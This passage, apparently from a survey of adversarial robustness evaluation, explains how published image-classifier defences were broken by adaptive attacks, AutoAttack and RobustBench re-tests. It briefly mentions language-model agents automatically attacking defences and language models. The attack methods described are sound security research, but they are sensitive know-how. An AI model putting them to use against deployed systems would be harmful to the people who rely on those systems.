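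A second version of the defence drops the classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack only tried to raise the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. If that also raises the frog detector's score by the same amount, the loss grows but the answer is still "frog". Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss function inconsistent, meaning that a higher loss doesn't always bring the attacker closer to success, so even an attack that finds the highest possible loss could fail.

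They fixed the first attack by choosing a wrong class t in advance. The new attack first increases

z(t) − the largest z(i) with i ≠ t

until the classifier answers t by a small margin, and from then on increases only h(t). They ran it for 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered pictures, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A similar repair reduced the second version from 55% to 37%, which is below ordinary adversarial training. When they doubled the steps to 200 and used ten random starts, accuracy fell by only one more point. That is some evidence that the new figures are close to the truth, though they are still upper bounds.

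### Checks that designers ran and misread

The designers of the error-correcting codes defence plotted accuracy against the limit on how much an attack could change each pixel. Accuracy fell steeply, which they took as crucial evidence that their defence did not rely on obfuscated gradients. But at a limit of 0.5, which lets an attack turn any picture plain grey, accuracy was still nearly 40%, well above guessing. Tramèr and colleagues read the same curve as a sign of a broken attack. They found that the defence's implementation took logarithms and exponentials in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and changing the loss function brought accuracy below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class brought it under 5%.

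The speech defence transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks. One was almost exactly what Tramèr's team would have chosen, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. The team implemented this attack as the paper described it, and it worked every time. They couldn't find out why the original had failed, because the designers had not released their attack code.

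An evaluator can therefore design a suitable adaptive attack, run it and still learn very little about the defence. Readers need evidence that the attack would have found adversarial examples if any existed. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed testing the attack on a modified version of the defended network that is known to have an adversarial example. They keep all but the network's last layer, and train a new last layer to distinguish slightly altered versions of a picture from versions altered up to the permitted limit. The modified network classifies the original picture differently from at least one permitted alteration of it, so an adversarial example certainly exists. If the designers' attack can't find one, it is too weak to support their claim of robustness.

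Zimmermann's team applied this test to thirteen defences, six of which were also in the 2020 re-test. The original attacks failed it for eleven of the thirteen. In one case, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. With corrected code and more steps, it reduced that defence's robust accuracy from about 60% to at most 1%.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, either. The attack on the mixed-precision ensemble got a perfect score even though the ensemble's designers had mistakenly aimed it away from the network's own answer instead of the true label. As a result, when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't catch this mistake because the modified network's answer always matches the true label.

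### The defenders' side

A designer who claims robustness has to rule out every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of yet, while a re-tester needs only one that works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Re-testers also have hindsight. Tramèr and colleagues had the finished defences, with code and published results whose oddities showed where to look, and they knew which similar ideas had failed. The Brendel and Bethge attack, which finally broke the ensemble, wasn't available when the ensemble's designers first published.

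Hindsight doesn't fully excuse the designers, however. PGD alone had already cut that ensemble's accuracy to 7%, and Tramèr's team used well-known tools throughout, in simpler attacks than the designers' own. Twelve of the thirteen design teams confirmed the results, and the other didn't reply.

Tramèr and colleagues say that the re-test did not show the ideas were worthless. The network inside ME-Net kept about 10% accuracy under attack on its own, which they found remarkable for a network without adversarial training. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the design of the error-correcting codes defence, tested it with adaptive attacks and found it more robust than ordinary ensembles.

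Re-testers can get an attack wrong too, and an attack that breaks the threat model makes a defence look worse than it is. In 2024 a team that included Carlini and Tramèr made this mistake when testing a defence that combines a network's answers at several noisy resolutions, and reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the limit of 8/255 to each round separately, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort, who had co-designed the defence, measured over 20% accuracy for a stronger version of it on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes.

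The corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges the bug but still finds the original claims far too high. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The re-testers now save their adversarial examples and check them with a separate program.

This is demanding for designers, who need a new attack for every defence and the skill to build it. Tramèr and colleagues thought this was unavoidable, because a defence can be built to stop any given attack without being robust. They wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but that has become less true. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had language-model agents try to break published defences. The best combination of agents broke 37% of those with real research code and 87%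 of versions rewritten to be easy to analyse. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented stronger attacks on language models than more than 30 existing methods, and argues that every test of a defence should include at least this kind of automated search.

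## AutoAttack: fifty published models under one fixed test

The teams led by Athalye and Tramèr corrected published scores by studying one defence at a time. The 2019 guidelines still left the step size, the number of steps and the loss function to whoever ran the attack, usually the defence's designer. Croce and Hein, of the University of Tübingen, found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could evaluate a defence badly. They blamed the lack of a test that works on new defences without adjustment, and in 2020 they built one. AutoAttack consists of four attacks whose settings they fixed in advance, so two people who run it on the same network should get nearly the same score.

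### A step size that adjusts itself

PGD moves every pixel value by the same distance at every step, and the best distance varies from network to network. On a network by Kim and Wang, PGD left 59.16% accuracy with steps a tenth as long as the limit and 51.29% with steps twice as long as the limit. On a network by Carmon and colleagues, the long steps were weaker, leaving 63.15% accuracy compared with 62.01% for the short ones. The loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running the attack for longer doesn't make up for a badly chosen distance. The number of steps a paper reports is therefore a poor measure of the attack's strength.

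The first part of AutoAttack is Auto-PGD, which chooses the distance as it goes. It starts with steps of twice the limit, long enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
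2. The last check left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

For example, if the loss rose in only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%), the step size is too large. The second condition catches attacks that cycle without making progress. An attack could repeatedly raise the loss slightly for three steps and then lower it sharply in the fourth, which would satisfy the three-quarters rule without raising the loss overall.

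Each time Auto-PGD halves its step size, it restarts from the best picture it has found. The long early steps explore the allowed region, and the shorter later ones search for improvements near the best picture so far. Each step also carries over part of the previous move, which keeps the early steps from jumping about too much. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

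Croce and Hein compared the two methods on four well-studied networks, giving PGD 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes. Auto-PGD left the lowest accuracy on all four, often after far fewer steps. PGD with very long steps did best against a handful of other defences, and Croce and Hein suspect that these defences had distorted the loss so badly that jumping around almost at random worked better than climbing it.

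### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

A classifier gives every class a score, which researchers call a logit, and answers with the highest. PGD normally tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which first turns the scores z into probabilities p and then takes the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

cross-entropy = −log p_y

The slope of this loss is a weighted sum of the slopes of the scores:

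∇ₓ cross-entropy = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓ z_y + the sum of pᵢ · ∇ₓ zᵢ over the wrong classes i

Suppose a picture of a frog gets scores of 10 for "frog", 8 for "cat" and 5 for "truck". The probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006, so the weights are −0.124, 0.118 and 0.006. The attack mainly pushes the frog score down and the cat score up, as it should.

Multiplying every score by 100 keeps the classes in the same order for every picture, so the network makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust as before. But with scores of 1,000, 800 and 500, the probability of "cat" is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Neural networks usually run in single-precision arithmetic, which can't represent a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero and the probability of "frog" as exactly 1. All three weights are then zero, and so is the slope. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so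 a tiny slope would work as well as a large one, but a slope of exactly zero has no sign, so PGD leaves the picture unchanged.

The second part of AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD again with a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − the highest score of a wrong class) / (the highest score − the third-highest score)

For the frog this is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. With the larger scores it is −(1,000 − 800)/(1,000 − 500), which is still −0.4. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class has the highest score. For example, scores of 8, 9 and 5 would give +0.25. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator. It avoids the probabilities, but goes from −2 to −200 when the scores grow a hundredfold, so an extreme enough scale could in principle cause trouble there too.

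This can happen without anyone multiplying the scores on purpose. Atzmon and colleagues had published a CIFAR-10 network whose scores were very large. Croce and Hein attacked it with 100 steps of PGD after dividing the scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original scores, almost every entry of the slope was zero and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the scores restored the slope and greatly lowered the measured accuracy, although it didn't change the network's decisions.

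Croce and Hein also ran PGD on the undivided scores with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and then ran Auto-PGD. All seven attacks left 78.94% accuracy, against 81.30% with no attack. Since the result was the same to the second decimal whatever the settings, the attacks' steps were almost certainly not changing the picture, and the two-point drop probably came from the random starting points. AutoAttack as a whole left 40.22%. Atzmon's team had reported a similar figure, 43.17%, so this failure had not misled them.

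The choice of loss also made a large difference on networks with less obvious problems. A network by Wang and Zhang kept 65.1% accuracy against PGD with long steps when the attack used cross-entropy, 61.6% when it used the Carlini and Wagner loss, and 39.7% when it used DLR.

### Two attacks that work differently

Both versions of Auto-PGD work by increasing a loss and could fail for the same reason, so AutoAttack adds two attacks from earlier papers. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the picture, and the evaluator then checks whether that change is within the limit. At each step, FAB estimates the distance to each wrong answer by dividing the correct class's lead by the rate at which the lead shrinks as the picture changes. If "frog" leads "cat" by 2 and that lead shrinks by 100 per unit of change, the border with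 "cat" is about 0.02 away, inside the usual limit of 0.031. FAB moves to the nearest estimated border while staying close to the original picture, then estimates again. Multiplying the scores by 100 would multiply both the lead and its rate of shrinking by 100, leaving the distance at 0.02, which may help explain why FAB often works on networks where cross-entropy fails.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that doesn't use slopes, so a defence can't mislead it by spoiling them. It changes a randomly placed square of the picture, checks the network's scores and keeps the change if the scores have moved towards a wrong answer. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on, and the attack stops after 5,000 tries.

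The four attacks run in a fixed order: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, FAB, then Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed. This saves time and doesn't affect the score.

Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on every picture. Some of the results from the first version of the test show why they wanted all four:

| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
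|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.56% | 46.03% | 45.37% | 53.10% | 44.29% |
| New training loss | 93.52% | 85.58% | 0.49% | 0.03% | 35.83% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 1.90% | 1.20% | 15.58% | 71.76% | 0.18% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 79.28% | 32.38% | 31.27% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 17.99% |

On Mądry's network, the three slope-based attacks came within two points of one another. At least one attack failed almost completely on each of the other networks. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack did better than both versions of Auto-PGD. Athalye's team had listed this kind of result, where a black-box attack beats a white-box one, as a sign of misleading slopes. The DLR version of Auto-PGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 11 points behind the best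 attack on any network, whereas the cross-entropy version was once 85 points behind.

Running the full set of attacks takes computing time, and on many networks most of it is wasted. In *Less is more* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested four networks with different parts of AutoAttack switched on and off. On the three that had no obfuscated gradients, the two versions of Auto-PGD accounted for practically all the successful attacks. For one of these, FAB and Square Attack took more than three quarters of the 41 minutes needed to test 1,000 pictures, and neither succeeded on any picture. On the fourth network, which did have obfuscated gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 77% to 86%. Melis, Scionis and colleagues doubt that the full set is worth the computing time for ordinary robust networks. That is reasonable if the evaluator already knows that the network is ordinary,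 but evaluators usually run the test to find that out.

### The re-test

Croce and Hein published two versions of the test. The first ran each of the three slope-based attacks from five random starting points, without aiming at a particular wrong class. In August 2020 they replaced it with a version that runs the cross-entropy attack once and aims DLR and FAB at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. Both versions count any wrong answer as a success. Croce and Hein (2020) report on *AutoAttack*, the public page for their code, that the new version is faster and more accurate, and handles data with many classes better.

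The DLR loss needed a small change for attacks that target a chosen class. If the target is "truck", the third-ranked class in the frog example, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 10 − 5. The loss then stays at −1 however the picture changes, so its slope is zero. The targeted version therefore replaces the third-highest score on the bottom with the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores. If a fourth class scored 3, the loss would be −5/(10 − 4), or about −0.83, and it would change with the picture.

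The first re-test covered over 40 classifiers, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The exception was a network by Alayrac and colleagues, which scored 56.92% under AutoAttack and 56.30% in the paper. Alayrac's team had run their own attack from 180 starting points with 200 steps each, far more than AutoAttack used. The new version of AutoAttack lowered the network's score to 56.03%.

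The second re-test covered over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and the figures from here on come from it. Again, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the designers had reported for every network but one. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, which scored 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in its designers' own test. Of the 49 networks without random components, 13 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Those 13 came from ten papers, eight of them accepted at leading conferences. One of the 13, a classifier of handwritten digits by Taghanaki and colleagues, fell from 64.25% to zero.

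On CIFAR-10, the test also reversed much of the ranking. Among the 25 networks tested at the usual limit of 8/255, these five had the highest reported scores:

| Network | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu, adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and colleagues, adversarial training with unlabelled data | 62.5% | 59.53% |
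| Zhang and Wang, feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 58.6% | 29.35% |

Mądry's network had a reported score of 47.04%, well below all five. Under AutoAttack it scored 44.04%, higher than four of them. A researcher who compared it with each of the five by published score, to decide which idea to build on, would have chosen the less robust one four times out of five.

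Adversarial training held up best, as it had in 2018. The most robust networks in the re-test all used variations on Mądry's method, and the biggest improvement came from training on more pictures, as Carmon and Alayrac had done. Larger networks weren't reliably more robust. The four networks in the table that collapsed had also used what their designers called adversarial training, so the name alone doesn't guarantee robustness. These four were among the defences against which PGD worked best with very long steps, which suggests that their gradients were obfuscated.

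Defences with random components required changes to the test because they can give different answers for the same picture on different runs. Croce and Hein averaged the slope over 20 computations at each step, as in the EOT method of Athalye's team. They left out FAB for most of these defences because it stops very close to the border between two answers, where a little randomness can change the answer back. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine results, and in one case from 47.6% to 9.9%. Cross-entropy was the best single attack here, despite its trouble with large scores. It keeps lowering the network's confidence in the right answer, so the answer tends to stay wrong across runs.

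The re-test has weaknesses. Some designers didn't reply or couldn't supply their networks, so it leaves out defences that nobody could check, and a few networks had to be retrained from published code. Some papers had measured their scores on only part of the test pictures. Differences like these might explain a gap of one or two percentage points, but not a gap of thirty.

### What fixed settings add, and what they leave open

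AutoAttack is still a static test, though its attacks are much stronger and more varied than the usual PGD run. Its fixed settings remove a conflict of interest. Designers who tune an attack on their own defence have little reason to keep tuning once the attack fails, but with AutoAttack they have nothing to tune. The fixed settings also make scores comparable, because a difference between two networks no longer depends on who attacked them.

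Designers took up AutoAttack quickly. The list that Croce and Hein kept on their code page includes a dozen CIFAR-10 networks from 2020 whose reported scores are within a tenth of a point of the re-test. One by Gowal and colleagues scored 65.87% in its paper and 65.88% on the list. Most of these designers had presumably run AutoAttack themselves. The close agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, which is a real improvement, but two runs of the same test can both give scores that are too high. The older kind of error also persisted. A network by Jin and Rinard on the same list has a reported score of 71.22% and a re-tested score of 1.35%.

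Croce and colleagues then made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose organisers run the test independently of the models' designers. *Less is more* describes AutoAttack as the most used framework for evaluating robustness, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still uses it to compare networks.

Croce and Hein wrote that AutoAttack "should become the minimal test for any new defense". They did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

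In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) later used a program to build a set of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever attack improved the set most for its computing time. They ran the finished set, without tuning, on 45 top defences from the RobustBench leaderboard. For 29 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the best previous evaluation.

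Four of the defences that Tramèr's team broke by hand were also in the AutoAttack re-test, which gives a rough idea of how much a human expert adds:

| Defence | Reported to Croce and Hein's standard | After AutoAttack | After Tramèr's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 30.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| New training loss | 31.4% | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 52.8% | 26.3% | 32% |
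| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 52.4% | 18.50% | 0.16% |

The second column gives the designers' own scores as Croce and Hein recorded them. The comparison is loose because the two teams did not always attack the same network, and on the ensemble defence AutoAttack used a limit of 0.02 while Tramèr's team used 0.01. On the first two defences, the fixed test led to the same conclusion as the experts' attacks without any study of the defence, and on ME-Net it did slightly better than theirs. On k-Winners-Take-All it exposed most of the error but left 18.50% accuracy. An evaluator who stopped there would have credited the defence with robustness that an attack designed for it almost entirely removed.

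## RobustBench: a public leaderboard with entry rules

AutoAttack gave everyone the same test, but designers could choose not to run it. Croce, Hein and six colleagues from EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton University therefore built RobustBench, a website that ranks defended image classifiers by robust accuracy. The organisers run the attacks themselves, so a submitted network must withstand them to rank highly.

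Croce and colleagues describe the shortcomings of earlier projects that tried to compare defences. Competitions had closing dates, so they recorded only the best defences at the time. DEEPSEC averaged its results over attacks. The RobustML site collected designers' claims and outsiders' attempts to refute them, but it required no standard attack, and outsiders didn't submit results often enough. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry and accepts lower robustness scores from anyone with a stronger attack.

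### The conditions of entry

To enter RobustBench, designers must have a public paper and give the organisers the trained network, though they needn't release it to anyone else. Until they hand it over, they may report their own AutoAttack score, which the organisers mark as unverified and can remove if they never receive the network. RobustBench ranks networks separately for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest ranking, for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, had 98 defended networks in April 2026.

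Three features disqualify a classifier, because each can make standard attacks fail without making the classifier robust.

RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradient with respect to the input image is zero, as happens with thermometer encoding. Gradient-based attacks fail on these classifiers, and gradient-free attacks are generally weaker. An expert can work around the problem with BPDA, but has to find a suitable approximation for each defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone, so they expected to lose little by excluding these classifiers.

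Randomness also disqualifies a classifier. It makes an attacker's estimate of the slope noisy, and averaging over many draws doesn't always fix this. Robust accuracy becomes harder to define too, because the classifier's answer can change from run to run.

RobustBench also excludes classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image, as Defense-GAN does when it searches for the closest image its generator can produce. Computing gradients through such a search is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation, and evaluators usually have to write a loss function by hand for each defence.

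These rules would have kept out at least four of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients in 2018.

### When AutoAttack is not enough

The k-Winners-Take-All network of Xiao and colleagues met all three conditions. Each layer keeps the k strongest signals and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the picture can alter which signals are kept, so the output changes abruptly, and the slope at one picture is a poor guide to the output for similar pictures.

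Xiao's team had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and more than ten points of that reduction came from Square Attack, the only one of the four attacks that uses no slopes. A black-box attack shouldn't find so much that three white-box attacks have missed, so the organisers looked further. They ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had therefore uncovered 34 of at least 45 points of overestimated robustness. The organisers found the other 11 with a very simple adaptive attack. (The 0.16% that Tramèr's team measured was for a different network with the same defence, so it appears on the leaderboard only as a note.)

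The organisers turned this case into a general check. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks, which means more than 20 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The organisers then mark the entry as potentially unreliable and try an adaptive attack.

The leaderboard ranks networks by a second robust accuracy column, which holds the lowest figure that any attack has produced. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, this figure is lower than the AutoAttack figure for 16 of the 98 networks. The difference is under 0.4 points for 12 of them. The other four are the k-Winners-Take-All network and three that were each made by adding a component to a network already on the leaderboard.

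Two of these three use MeanSparse, a step that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals around their average. Its designers added it to several leading networks, including the one from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The third adds a block that solves a differential equation in which small disturbances should die away. The RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100 has one more case.

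| Added component and original network | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a network by Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a CIFAR-100 network by Wang and colleagues | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, on a network by Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

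Each component improved its network by one to five points when tested with AutoAttack alone. Under better attacks, all four modified networks were less robust than the originals. The attackers used Auto-PGD with BPDA against MeanSparse. Against the differential-equation block, they added adversarial examples computed on the original network, the same method that had exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding. The warning is on the entry with the differential-equation block but on none of the MeanSparse entries, so some overestimates have no warning.

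Ignoring the second column gives the wrong ranking. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) used the AutoAttack column and so named the MeanSparse network, at 75.28%, as the most robust.

The column also depends on people sending in results. For the other 82 networks it repeats the AutoAttack figure, which may mean that stronger attacks failed or that nobody tried any. None of the notes on the April 2026 CIFAR-10 ranking mentions the automatically built set of attacks by Liu, Peng and Tang, although it had produced lower figures for most of the leaderboard defences they tested. Only one entry, a network that classifies just 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, also has a lower bound. Its designers proved that it is robust on 32.24% of the test pictures, and it still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its score can be at most 0.4 points too high.

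### From 44% to 74%

Croce and colleagues found that many published scores were far too high, and the leaderboard still lists the worst cases. Four defences on the CIFAR-10 ranking, two of which appeared at leading conferences, have a robust accuracy below 1.5%, just above the 0% of an undefended network.

All the entries below 40% come from papers released by June 2020, a few months after AutoAttack came out. Designers who run AutoAttack before publishing can find that a defence fails, then repair or abandon it. They can also choose not to submit it, so the lack of later failures on the leaderboard doesn't show that designers have stopped producing weak defences.

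The top of the ranking gives a more encouraging picture. These are some of the networks that raised the best score:

| Date | Network | No attack | Lowest figure under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.56% |
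| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last of these was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. All seven use adversarial training, the method that had survived every earlier re-test, with more pictures, larger networks and better training procedures.

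This is the best evidence that research on adversarial robustness made real progress. The share of test pictures that the network gets wrong, either with or without an attack, fell from 56% to 26%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, so designers didn't sacrifice ordinary accuracy for robustness. All the figures come from the same test under the same threat model. The robustness scores are upper bounds and some may be a little too high, but extra attacks on the leading adversarially trained networks have lowered their scores very little. An error of a point or two would hardly matter against a gain of almost 30 points.

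The best network on the leaderboard with the same architecture as Mądry's and no extra training images scores 58.04%, so better training procedures alone account for about 14 points of the gain. The other 16 points came with extra images, real or synthetic, and mostly with larger networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) provide separate evidence that the score reflects something real in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They altered random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting pictures varied. Real photographs of one class vary in about 10 to 20 directions. For an undefended network the figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the network accepted almost any kind of picture as a cat given the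 right small adjustments. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower figures, but even the most robust were far from the figure for real photographs.

### How the current leader was trained

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why the CIFAR-10 problem remained unsolved, and whether more computing power would solve it. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. Seven settings of the image generators gave them pictures of differing quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss, part of which they measured on attacked pictures:

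loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the results, and B and E depend on image quality. A larger network shrinks the A/N^α term and more images shrink the B/D^β term, but neither affects E.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder had too many parameters for the number of images it was trained on. Using the same amount of compute, Bartoldson's team trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%, almost a point higher. They reached 73.71% with more compute and 300 million distinct synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in the original CIFAR-10 training set.

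Making networks and training sets much larger looks impractical. The formula predicts that, because of E, robust accuracy will level off at about 90% however large they become. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The current leader took a little over 10²¹ operations. This forecast extends the formula far beyond the networks that Bartoldson's team trained and assumes today's training methods, which the team expects others to improve.

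### A target that is partly impossible

Bartoldson and colleagues then looked into why accuracy should level off below 100%. They took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack and showed the altered versions to three people and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. In some, the object had become unrecognisable, and in others the attack had changed the picture so that it convincingly showed an object of the wrong class.

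The 8/255 limit is supposed to be small enough that the true label never changes. Whether this holds hardly matters for most networks, because an attack can fool them with meaningless noise. Against a very robust network, the attack has to change what the picture appears to show, and 8/255 is sometimes enough on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Robust accuracy then counts the network's answer as an error, even though a person would give the same answer. Excluding these invalid pictures raises the leader's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people can classify all the pictures that the network got right, they would average 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, close to the predicted ceiling.

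The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these pictures, though their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered ones. The exact share of invalid pictures is therefore uncertain, but no network can be expected to reach 100% on this test.

Real attackers don't have to keep to small pixel changes, and a network trained to resist one kind of change may be helpless against another. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation, describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues with 16 networks and nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The networks did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each one.

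Croce and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't make a network safe to use. They chose the rule because it is the most studied, and say that robustness to small pixel changes also has uses outside security, such as helping to adapt a network to a new task. Researchers have proposed many other ways to measure how much a picture has changed. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) list several, including some based on human perception, but note that limits on pixel changes remain by far the most common.

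### Easily detected attacks, and defences left out

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the standard changes are unrealistically strong because they are easy to detect. Their detector measures how strongly each spatial frequency is present in a picture, from broad patches to fine grain, and passes the results to a simple classifier. AutoAttack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every picture, but one version of the detector caught all the altered pictures. That version missed 53% of the pictures altered by DeepFool and 43% of those altered by the Carlini and Wagner attack, both of which look for the smallest change that fools the network. AutoAttack remained easier to detect at smaller limits, and detection became easier on larger pictures.

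The experiment is weak evidence about the ranking, however. Lorenz's team attacked a network with no defence, which a tiny change can fool. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack stop at such a change, while most of the attacks in AutoAttack keep raising the loss and use much more of the change they are allowed. On a robust network tiny changes usually fail, so successful attacks have to make larger ones. The detector was also tested only against static attacks, which didn't take it into account. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten detectors with attacks that did. Lorenz and colleagues are right that robust accuracy doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against a complete system with a detector, but RobustBench isn't designed to measure that.

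One drawback of the entry rules is that they exclude even randomised defences that work. The designers of such a defence would have to persuade readers with their own adaptive attacks, as everyone did before 2020. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias and promise to relax the rules once someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds of defence. Later results support their caution. Diffusion-based purification, for example, cleans pictures with a randomised image generator before classifying them. Talluri reports that its robustness collapsed when attackers computed the slopes correctly and sampled enough random draws.

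### Whether a high rank makes a better network

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard were on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The gap is much smaller for the current leader, whose 93.68% accuracy is about a point below that of the undefended network on the leaderboard, though the best undefended networks anywhere reach 99.5%.

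*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers. The eleven adversarially trained models averaged 74% accuracy, against 82% for their ordinary counterparts, and their accuracy varied more from class to class. But they were far more robust to attack, and they relied more on an object's shape than on its texture, as people do. When shape and texture indicated different classes, they chose the class matching the shape 72% of the time, compared with 29% for the ordinary networks. None of the five networks with the best overall scores was adversarially trained.

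Croce and colleagues had found similarly mixed results among the CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust ones tended to be more accurate on pictures from other sources, and their accuracy was more even across classes. But most gave their answers probabilities well below their actual accuracy, and they were worse than ordinary networks at detecting pictures that belonged to none of their classes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that robust networks are valuable well beyond security, partly because their internal signals seem easier for people to interpret. Someone choosing a network for such a purpose would still have to test it for that, because its rank reflects only its accuracy under small pixel changes.

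## Defences that pass the standard test without being robust

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but some later papers describe it as much more than that. *CLIPure* calls it "the strongest adaptive attacks", and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, call its parts "four advanced adaptive attacks". However, AutoAttack adapts only its step size to each defence and doesn't change its method. If it happens to work badly against a particular design, the designers can publish a record score in good faith.

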